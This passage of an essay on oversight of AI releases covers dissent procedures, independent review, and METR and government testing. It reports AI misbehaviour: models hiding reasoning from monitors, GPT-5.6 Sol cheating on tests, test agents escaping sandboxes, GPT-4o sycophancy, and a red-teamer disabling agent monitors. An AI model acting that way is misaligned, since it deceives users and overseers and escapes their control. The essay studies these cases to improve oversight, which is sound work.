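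NASA probably made the right choice in August. It is hard to say how much its dissent procedure contributed, because the thruster failures were public knowledge and the astronauts had another way home. Investigators said the same programme had launched them after accepting the thruster risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". NASA admitted that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Accepting the risk at launch also served the aim of keeping the second company in business, and no objection stopped the flight.

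### Why people keep quiet

Fear of punishment is only one reason employees withhold concerns. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled an important issue they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. About a quarter thought speaking up would make no difference, slightly more than the share who feared retaliation. A rule against retaliation does not help people who expect their manager to hear the concern and change nothing.

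James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) found that many employees also follow unspoken rules they have never tested with their current boss, such as not going over a manager's head, not embarrassing a manager in public, and not raising a problem without solid data. Rodney Rocha kept his angry email about the Columbia photographs to himself because he did not want to go over his manager's head. People bring such rules with them from earlier jobs, so they can withhold concerns even from an approver who has never punished anyone for speaking up.

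Senior people can reinforce the silence without noticing. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, described a review meeting two years after the Columbia accident where a senior manager said that items "don't have to be certified to fly". Nobody contradicted him, although he was not the most senior person there. The seven writers, all members of the group overseeing NASA's return to flight, thought junior staff would conclude that they could skip the rules too.

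These findings suggest some habits that take little effort. The approver can speak last, ask each specialist for a written view before the meeting, and ask "What would you need to see to change your mind?" instead of "Does anyone disagree?" On the night before the Challenger launch, Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one replied.

### Assigned critics and pre-mortems

If people won't volunteer objections, a leader can appoint a devil's advocate to make them. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those with any version of the devil's advocate. In related work, Nemeth and her colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments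 for the view they already held.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) reached a similar result in a study of 201 employees and managers working on a business decision in groups of three. Groups whose members all preferred the same option mostly sought information that supported it. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than assigning a devil's advocate did.

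An assigned critic can still be better than none. Earlier experiments on business cases, including one by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986), found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. It therefore makes sense to look for a real dissenter first and assign a critic only if there isn't one. Finding a dissenter may be easy in an AI company, since an anonymous poll of the evaluation team would often identify one. The approver could then give that person time to prepare and a place on the agenda.

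A pre-mortem avoids singling anyone out, because everyone in the group imagines that the project has already failed and writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, a figure consultants have repeated ever since.

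The figure comes from Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), but their study does not support that wording. They asked people to explain events, some described as certain and some as merely possible, then counted and classified the reasons. They could not score the reasons as correct because the events were hypothetical. People gave more reasons when they treated the outcome as certain, and it made little difference whether they imagined it in the past or the future. A longer list of reasons may be useful, but the study did not test whether it helps people predict or prevent failures.

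Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) later tested the technique more directly by giving 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university and having them assess it in different ways. A pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons or simply criticising it. This effect is helpful when an executive is overconfident, but the experiment did not show that people went on to make better decisions.

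A premortem for an AI release might take half an hour. The approver asks the group to imagine that the company withdrew the model after three months because it caused serious harm, and each person writes an explanation without discussing it. The main benefit may be social, since people who would hesitate to say "I think this release will go wrong" are only doing what the approver asked.

### Channels at AI companies

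AI companies took up the subject of dissent under some pressure. In May 2024 Vox revealed that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.

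OpenAI has since published a Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline. Under its Preparedness Framework, any employee can use the policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a problem with how the company applies it, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 let staff report possible violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer's conduct could go to the board. The company also promised to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

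These channels mainly handle broken rules. A tester may accept that the company has followed every rule and still think the model is too dangerous to release. NASA's and the NRC's procedures are for that kind of disagreement. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close, because executives had to send the board any internal feedback along with their decision. But neither company's framework promises that a specialist who objects to a release will get a written answer from the approver before it happens.

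California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

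Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports and responses with the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that an executive accused of wrongdoing does not receive that report. This is close to a duty to answer, but the timetable suits an investigation better than a release decision. A tester could object two weeks before a launch, and the directors might lawfully first hear of it two months after the launch.

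The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, a wider group than SB 53 covers. Like SB 53, it protects people from retaliation for speaking up but does not require an approver to listen to them before deciding.

In November 2026 some employees took their doubts to the press. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Researchers reported that such models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop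 training new models. Staff feared executives would put profit before safety, and several thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

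Anonymous sources cannot show how common these views are, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. The companies could find out by asking everyone who has tested a given model, in an anonymous poll, whether they would release it. They could then give the approver the result. Neither company's reply addressed the complaint that executives were out of touch. Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, though, and also applies to dissent. A channel that opens only when a company proposes a public release would miss objections to using the model internally or to training it at all.

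### Floods and vetoes

The NRC's experience suggests that an open channel won't bury executives in complaints. Its thousands of staff have filed at most 25 non-concurrences a year, although fear may have kept that number down. Critics of the NRC complain more about speed than volume. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) wants the agency to handle differing professional opinions faster, resolve more of them without escalation, and match the effort on each to its importance for safety. Those requests make sense for an AI company too, since its approver may have days rather than months to decide.

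Suppressing objections also takes time. Hyde and colleagues use "churn" for disputes that drag on and distract a project. In their experience, the most common kind occurs when a programme has accepted a risk, people still strongly disagree, and nobody has filed a Formal Dissent to force an answer. Churn also occurs when somebody threatens to file one and doesn't. A deadline for objections would help in both cases.

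The fear of vetoes has more substance. Suppose 20 specialists work on a release, and each would wrongly object to 5% of acceptable models. If they err independently and any one of them can block the release, the share of acceptable models that the company blocks is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

No company would keep such a rule for long. But if the approver only has to answer each objection, the same specialists will raise an average of one mistaken objection per acceptable model (20 × 0.05), which might take somebody a day to answer.

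Suppose a model has a serious hidden flaw, and each of 20 specialists has a 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 19% for two senior reviewers who each have the same 10% chance. These numbers are invented, and the real advantage of asking 20 people is smaller because specialists who rely on the same test report will miss many of the same flaws. Still, the calculation is a good argument for letting many people raise objections while giving very few the power to block a deployment.

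| | Duty to answer | Power to block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who should have it | Everyone who worked on the tests or safeguards | One or two people whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch |
| Cost of a mistaken objection | Time to write a reply | A delayed or cancelled release |
| How it can fail | The approver writes a weak reply and releases the model anyway | Colleagues press the blocker to give way, or the company appoints someone who never blocks |

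Those who can block a decision face pressure to give way. Thiokol in effect had a veto over the Challenger launch, but its own managers withdrew the objection under pressure from NASA. If Boisjoly had been entitled to a written answer from Jesse Moore, who was responsible for the final review, his bosses could still have changed the company's recommendation, but they could not have stopped his objection from reaching Moore.

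A duty to answer needs some safeguard against empty replies. The company can require the reply before release, send it and the objection unedited to the board's safety committee, and let the objector add a sentence on whether the reply addresses the objection. A director who knows no biology can often see that an approver has answered a different question from the one the specialist asked. When that happens, the committee can hold the release for a few days while someone independent looks at the disagreement.

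## Independent review before approval

An independent review is an assessment by people who neither built the system nor answer to those who want it released. It can settle a disagreement between a specialist and an approver and find problems that nobody inside the company has noticed. Developers call many kinds of outside checking independent, so an approver has to ask what the reviewers are independent of.

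### Four kinds of independence

Reviewers need an independent reporting line, so that nobody who wants the release can overrule, demote or dismiss them. NASA's shuttle safety staff lacked one. After the loss of Columbia, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left without enough staff, independence or authority. The Board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, although NASA had told it in early briefings that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem.

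Money can compromise even a reviewer who has a separate employer. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. An auditor who challenged Enron's managers over the accounts risked losing those fees as well as the audit fees. Frauds at Enron and other companies led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling most such services to the companies they audit.

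Reviewers who don't depend on the developer for a job or a fee may still see only what it gives them. From 1985 to 2017 Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel for US Navy submarines. The Navy had good reason to want honest results, but it relied on the foundry's records, and the fraud ended only when a colleague noticed that the figures looked wrong. Independent access means that reviewers choose what to examine and can repeat tests themselves.

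Finally, reviewers need their own method, because checking the developer's work will not reveal that the developer asked the wrong question. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Five employees gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic messaged only those five to clarify what they had meant. It then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered.

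In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR could reach its own conclusion because it had tested the model itself and could draw on months of public use.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses 20% of serious flaws. If their errors are independent, both miss the same flaw 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their errors are correlated, the share of flaws that both miss is:

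p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the chance that each reviewer misses it and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (they always miss the same flaws). If p is 20% and ρ is 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of flaws.

| Correlation | Flaws that both miss | Of the flaws one reviewer misses, share the other catches |
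| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A company may therefore do better to hire a weaker second reviewer who works differently from the first. If the first reviewer misses 20% of flaws and the second independently misses 40%, 8% of flaws get past both (0.2 × 0.4). That is less than the 12% that get past both when the second reviewer misses half as many flaws but tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

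Reviewers who make different mistakes also raise different false alarms, so independent reviewers wrongly flag more models between them. If two reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of acceptable models, 19% of those models will be flagged by at least one reviewer when their errors are independent, and 14.5% when the correlation is 0.5. For a danger that could kill many people, the extra false alarms are probably worth accepting.

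People can make the same mistakes without talking to each other. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on those same parts.

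### Why reviewers of AI models miss the same flaws

Nobody has published a figure for the correlation between reviewers of frontier models, but there is good reason to expect it to be high. Reviewers often use the same tests. And if a model behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test, every reviewer whose tests look artificial will overestimate how well it behaves.

Independent reviewers may also rely on the developer's data. METR (2026) tried to measure how long software tasks could be before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed half of them, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. The model cheated so often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. Counting it as failure gave about 11 hours, discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting it as success gave more than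 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This was a sensible use of the available evidence, but if OpenAI's scores were wrong, both METR's conclusion and OpenAI's own would be wrong.

The developer's choice of what to show has the same effect. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who see only the report can find a gap in its argument, but they have little chance of finding an incident that its writers left out or never heard about.

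Companies increasingly use AI models as reviewers too, and these also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of benchmarks, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) recommends using several different models for important checks, such as scanning training tasks for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, and having people verify the results. Adding a second model from another developer is easy, but human verification is likely to add more.

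### NASA and the submarine service

Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme could waive technical rules that would have stopped a launch, as Marshall did with the O-ring constraint. To end this, the Columbia investigators wanted the new engineering authority to have "complete control over specifications and requirements, and waivers to them", according to the report summary that Spaceflight Now published. They also wanted a separate safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level.

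NASA created an independent technical authority in 2005 and soon replaced it with the present Technical Authorities, who work much more closely with the programmes. This helps them learn about problems early, but it also exposes them to the programmes' pressures, as happened on Starliner.

In 2003 NASA also set up its Engineering and Safety Center. The centre draws specialists from across NASA, industry and universities, and runs its own tests and analyses of risky projects. Any employee can ask it to look at a problem. It has its own budget, so a project manager cannot avoid an awkward test by refusing to pay for it. NASA can therefore check a project's conclusions by a different method as well as get a second opinion on them, although the centre can only advise.

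In August 2002, NASA formed a team with the Navy to study a stricter arrangement, the Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, and the team's interim report appeared less than four weeks before Columbia's launch, according to NASA (2003). The Navy had created SUBSAFE after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard.

SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. The programme manager controls the money and the schedule but may choose only among designs that a separate technical authority has found acceptable, so the manager cannot trade safety for time or money. The technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, and is not responsible for cost or delivery. A safety and quality office then checks for evidence, such as inspection records and test results, that the shipyard built what the technical authority approved. The Navy certifies a submarine only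 if all three agree.

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE certified. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, a Navy official told Congress that the Navy had never lost a certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem. He partly credited annual training in which every employee hears about the Thresher.

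This record is impressive, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of it is due to the division of authority. Submarine design also improved, and SUBSAFE covers a narrow set of dangers, mainly flooding and failure to surface afterwards. Its checks missed the Tacoma foundry's false results for decades. The Navy also knows much more about why hulls fail than anyone knows about why AI models misbehave. An AI company could quickly copy the three groups, but its technical authority would have few agreed standards to enforce.

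### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before it can carry passengers, but American law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The practical case for this is that the FAA could not hire enough engineers to check everything, and the manufacturer's staff know the aircraft best. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that 39% of those who answered a 2016 internal survey had perceived undue pressure.

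The 737 MAX's MCAS system pushed the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know about the extension, and agreed that the pilots' manual need not mention the system. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials, though a jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. In October 2018 and March 2019, two aircraft crashed after faulty readings from a single sensor on each triggered MCAS, killing 346 people in total.

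The FAA had full legal power to block the 737 MAX but lacked the facts that would have given it a reason to. Many of the people checking the plane on its behalf worked for Boeing. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and required manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems. An AI regulator with too few experts would be tempted to delegate its checks to AI developers' employees in the same way.

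### How often a drug regulator overrules its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether to approve a drug, and its advisory committees of outside experts can only make recommendations. A committee usually receives written briefings from both the company and the agency's own reviewers, hears from both in public, and then votes.

Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) departed from its advisory committees' recommendations 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015. In three-quarters of those cases, it was stricter than the committee. By contrast, Joseph Daval and colleagues (2023) found that from 2010 to 2021 the FDA approved drugs after 97% of the votes in favour of approval and about a third of the votes against. When it disagreed with a committee about approval, it was therefore more often lenient than strict.

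The two studies covered different sets of votes, and timing may explain part of the gap. A company whose drug the agency refuses can return years later with better evidence and win approval. If the advisers had voted against the drug, a researcher who looks only at the first decision would record that the agency followed the vote, while one who looks at the eventual outcome would record that it did not. Both studies found that the agency follows its advisers most of the time.

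The FDA's advisory committees have influence partly because the public can see when the agency goes against their advice. In November 2020, ten members of one committee voted that a key trial of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm was not good enough evidence that it worked, one was uncertain, and none voted in favour. When the agency approved the drug the following June, three members resigned in protest, and because the vote was public, people could see why. An AI executive who overrules a confidential review does not face the same public embarrassment.

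### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed AI companies' risk assessments on several terms. The table covers four of these reviews from 2026, including two discussed below: *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the risk from AI agents that developers use internally, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Review | Access | Time | Freedom to publish | Before a release? |
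| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, plus answers to more than two dozen questions | Three weeks | Anthropic could redact or veto the review | No, the model was already public |
| Anthropic's case on automated research | Unpublished supplement and correspondence | Seven weeks | Anthropic could redact or veto the review | No, the model had been public for a month when the review began |
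| Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | The most capable models they used internally, with raw reasoning and company data | Covered one month | No veto, but companies could redact their own information or leave silently | Not tied to a release |
| Acceleration of research at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Eleven weeks | METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions | Not tied to a release |

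The reviews have had some effect. After METR sent comments on the sabotage report, Anthropic revised it, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. An approver deciding before release would not have had that evidence.

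Reviewers who work inside a company can learn things that its documents don't show. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing a misbehaving AI model and attacking the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. According to the report, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to repeat the attack, because they need to reason in writing to do hard tasks.

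Anthropic went further in October, when it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. METR's longest investigation at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

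In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An approver needs to know this, but the review appeared nearly four months after 15 July.

METR now thinks regular reviews of a whole company are more promising than reviews of one model at its release, at least for the danger that a model pursues its own aims. Such a model could do harm inside the company before any release, and testing the model alone does not show whether the company's monitoring works. But a review that is several months old may not cover the model awaiting approval. Before each major release, the approver could ask the same reviewers for a short update on what has changed,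 including the new model's test results.

### Government testing and the Illinois audits

Two government bodies, now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release with the developers' consent. In late 2024 they published their first joint tests, on OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had access to both models before release but limited time to test them. The American testers got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most of their attempts with publicly known jailbreaks. The report on Claude appeared four weeks after the model's release, too late for the public to use it to object beforehand.

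Government testers can get unusually deep access. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the UK institute versions of its models with fewer safeguards, along with the private reasoning of its safety monitors. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse. The US centre tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent when it was already on sale and found a way to take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. The UK institute later examined newer models, including GPT-6 Astra.

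Governments can also bring classified knowledge of weapons, which a private evaluator would struggle to match. But the tests are voluntary, the testers depend on the developer for early access, and an institute that publishes something embarrassing might get less access next time. The testers report much of what they find privately to the developer, which doesn't hurt the approver as long as the developer's staff pass the findings on unedited.

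Illinois will be the first American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California's legislature passed a bill that included annual audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Legislators later removed an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

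An annual audit is a good way to find out whether a company kept its promises. Auditors can check whether staff ran the planned tests, whether anyone overrode a threshold, and whether objections reached the board. They can do this without a settled science of AI risk, and the results will help directors judge how far to trust the company's next release file. But a company may release several models between audits, so the findings will often arrive after the decisions they concern. The value of the audits will also depend on what auditors can see, how much they can publish, and whether a developer can replace an auditor it dislikes.

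### Secrecy and delay

Developers have real secrets to protect, such as details of a pathogen test that could help a terrorist or of a training method that could help a rival. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative about the pace of Anthropic's own research, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR responded by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report, but repeated the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

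Secrecy is a much weaker objection to review before approval than to publication. The chief executive and directors already have a right to the company's secrets, so the reviewers can give them everything, and a company that sends its board only the redacted version is hiding evidence from the directors.

A stronger objection is that review delays deployment. Three to seven weeks is a long time in a fast-moving industry, and the outside review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took three months. Reviewers can save time by examining the company's monitoring, security and test methods in advance, leaving only the new model for the final weeks. They will still need enough time with the finished model, because late changes can matter, as they did with MCAS. The approver should set the minimum review time before anyone announces a launch date, and a reviewer who gets less should say so on the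 first page.

### Scarce expertise and capture

Few people can do this work. METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff on its website, and several major developers want its attention. In its review of the February report, METR said it lacked the expertise to investigate Anthropic's assumption that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic's use of several evaluators is a reasonable answer, as long as they cover every danger between them. Companies could also hire people from aviation safety or clinical trials. They would miss more technical flaws, but going by the arithmetic above, they could still be valuable if they missed different ones.

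The sharpest criticism is that the reviewers are too close to the companies. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The paper quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. METR also began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on OpenAI's safety committee.

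METR is more financially independent than an ordinary auditor. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it accepts extensive free use of the companies' models. Its greater weakness is that it depends on the companies for access. METR admitted in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relations with them had influenced its choices. It let companies withdraw silently, pushed back on relatively few redactions, and sometimes omitted unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, which a director might want.

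METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and questioned the company's finding on a threshold, so it does not look like a captured reviewer. But outsiders cannot see the criticisms METR decided not to make, so the risk of capture remains even though METR has been open about it.

Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot remove its supervisors, Anthropic could end METR's access. Even legal authority does not guarantee independence. In 2009, a review led by the finance professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

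Some remedies are simple. A company can promise reviewers access for a fixed term, so that it cannot end a review because of an early finding, and it can rotate the reviewers. It can also let someone other than its executives commission the work. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk report, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that it had not done so for the August 2026 edition. If the Trust chose the reviewers and received their findings first, the reviewers would have less reason to please the managers they were assessing.

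### Advising and blocking

To stop a release, a reviewer who advises has to persuade the approver, while one who can block only has to withhold consent. If METR cannot finish its work, the company can release the model anyway, whereas a drug stays off the market until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. A reviewer who can block can also get better evidence, because the company has to answer its questions before it can sell the product.

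Giving a reviewer the power to block a deployment also has drawbacks. A regulator that approves a harmful product gets the blame, but few people notice the benefits lost when it delays a good one, so it may become too cautious. A company's leaders may also become less careful once someone else makes the final decision. The 737 MAX shows that a reviewer who depends on the manufacturer for information can approve a dangerous product and give people false confidence in it.

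METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing conclusions that relied on private information. For now, outside evaluators are advisers, and it would be risky to give a small nonprofit the final say over products used by hundreds of millions of people. A narrower veto would be easier to justify. The company could agree not to release a model until the reviewers had confirmed in writing that they had seen the evidence they asked for and had the agreed time to examine it. The reviewers would not have to certify that the model was safe, and a director with no technical training could understand a refusal to sign.

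## OpenAI's release decisions in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it released a model it had rated at its highest level of cyber risk, then cancelled the launch of that model's successor because of how the successor behaved in tests. The same published edition of the Preparedness Framework covered all three decisions, so a reader can ask about each what evidence existed, who saw it, who decided, whose view was overruled, and what OpenAI's public account leaves out.

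### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. A few days later it explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank for a company document.

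Most of the evidence before the launch was favourable. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users in a small A/B test liked it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said it "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly worried about its tone and style. None of the tests in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's rules for model behaviour already discouraged it.

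The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it measured users' approval, which OpenAI had partly trained the model to win. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this contributed to the problem, because people often prefer an answer that agrees with them. The testers were judging something other than approval, so their unease deserved more weight than its vagueness suggested.

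OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. It did not say who made the decision, or whether the testers put their case to that person. It also said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. In November 2025, however, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* that, according to three employees, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never led to a formal objection. Whoever approved the launch may then have heard a vaguer complaint than the specialists were making to one another.

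An approver cannot block every update that someone finds slightly odd. OpenAI describes its choice as launching the update or withholding it, but it could also have waited a few days while the testers collected answers they disliked and someone wrote a test for the pattern.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and similar issues as possible reasons to block a launch, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce the kind of update it had previously considered too subtle to mention. The first promise matters most to an approver because it allows a tester's judgement to outweigh a good metric, but OpenAI did not say who could block a launch on those grounds.

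### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

On 6 August 2026, after testing GPT-6 Astra for several days, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in the model, and announced this the next day. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

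OpenAI had recent reasons to be careful. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* that the company's test agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks. Astra was not involved in the worst escape, the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI deactivated another unreleased model that had played a key part in it, according to Fortune (2026).

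OpenAI paused Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security rules and spent the rest of August gathering evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test that uses known software flaws, but the result was hard to interpret because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different published flaw. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

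OpenAI's specialists also had Astra attack real products in a laboratory, and supervised it without giving it any ideas. Astra broke out of a web browser's protections after 29 hours. The specialists then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's defences, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

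Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, so anyone who wanted lighter safeguards could have cited these results.

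OpenAI nevertheless announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, presented the finding to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The finding was the right way to settle the conflict between the two sets of tests, because a successful attack proves more about a model's abilities than a failed one does.

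### What the approver of Astra accepted

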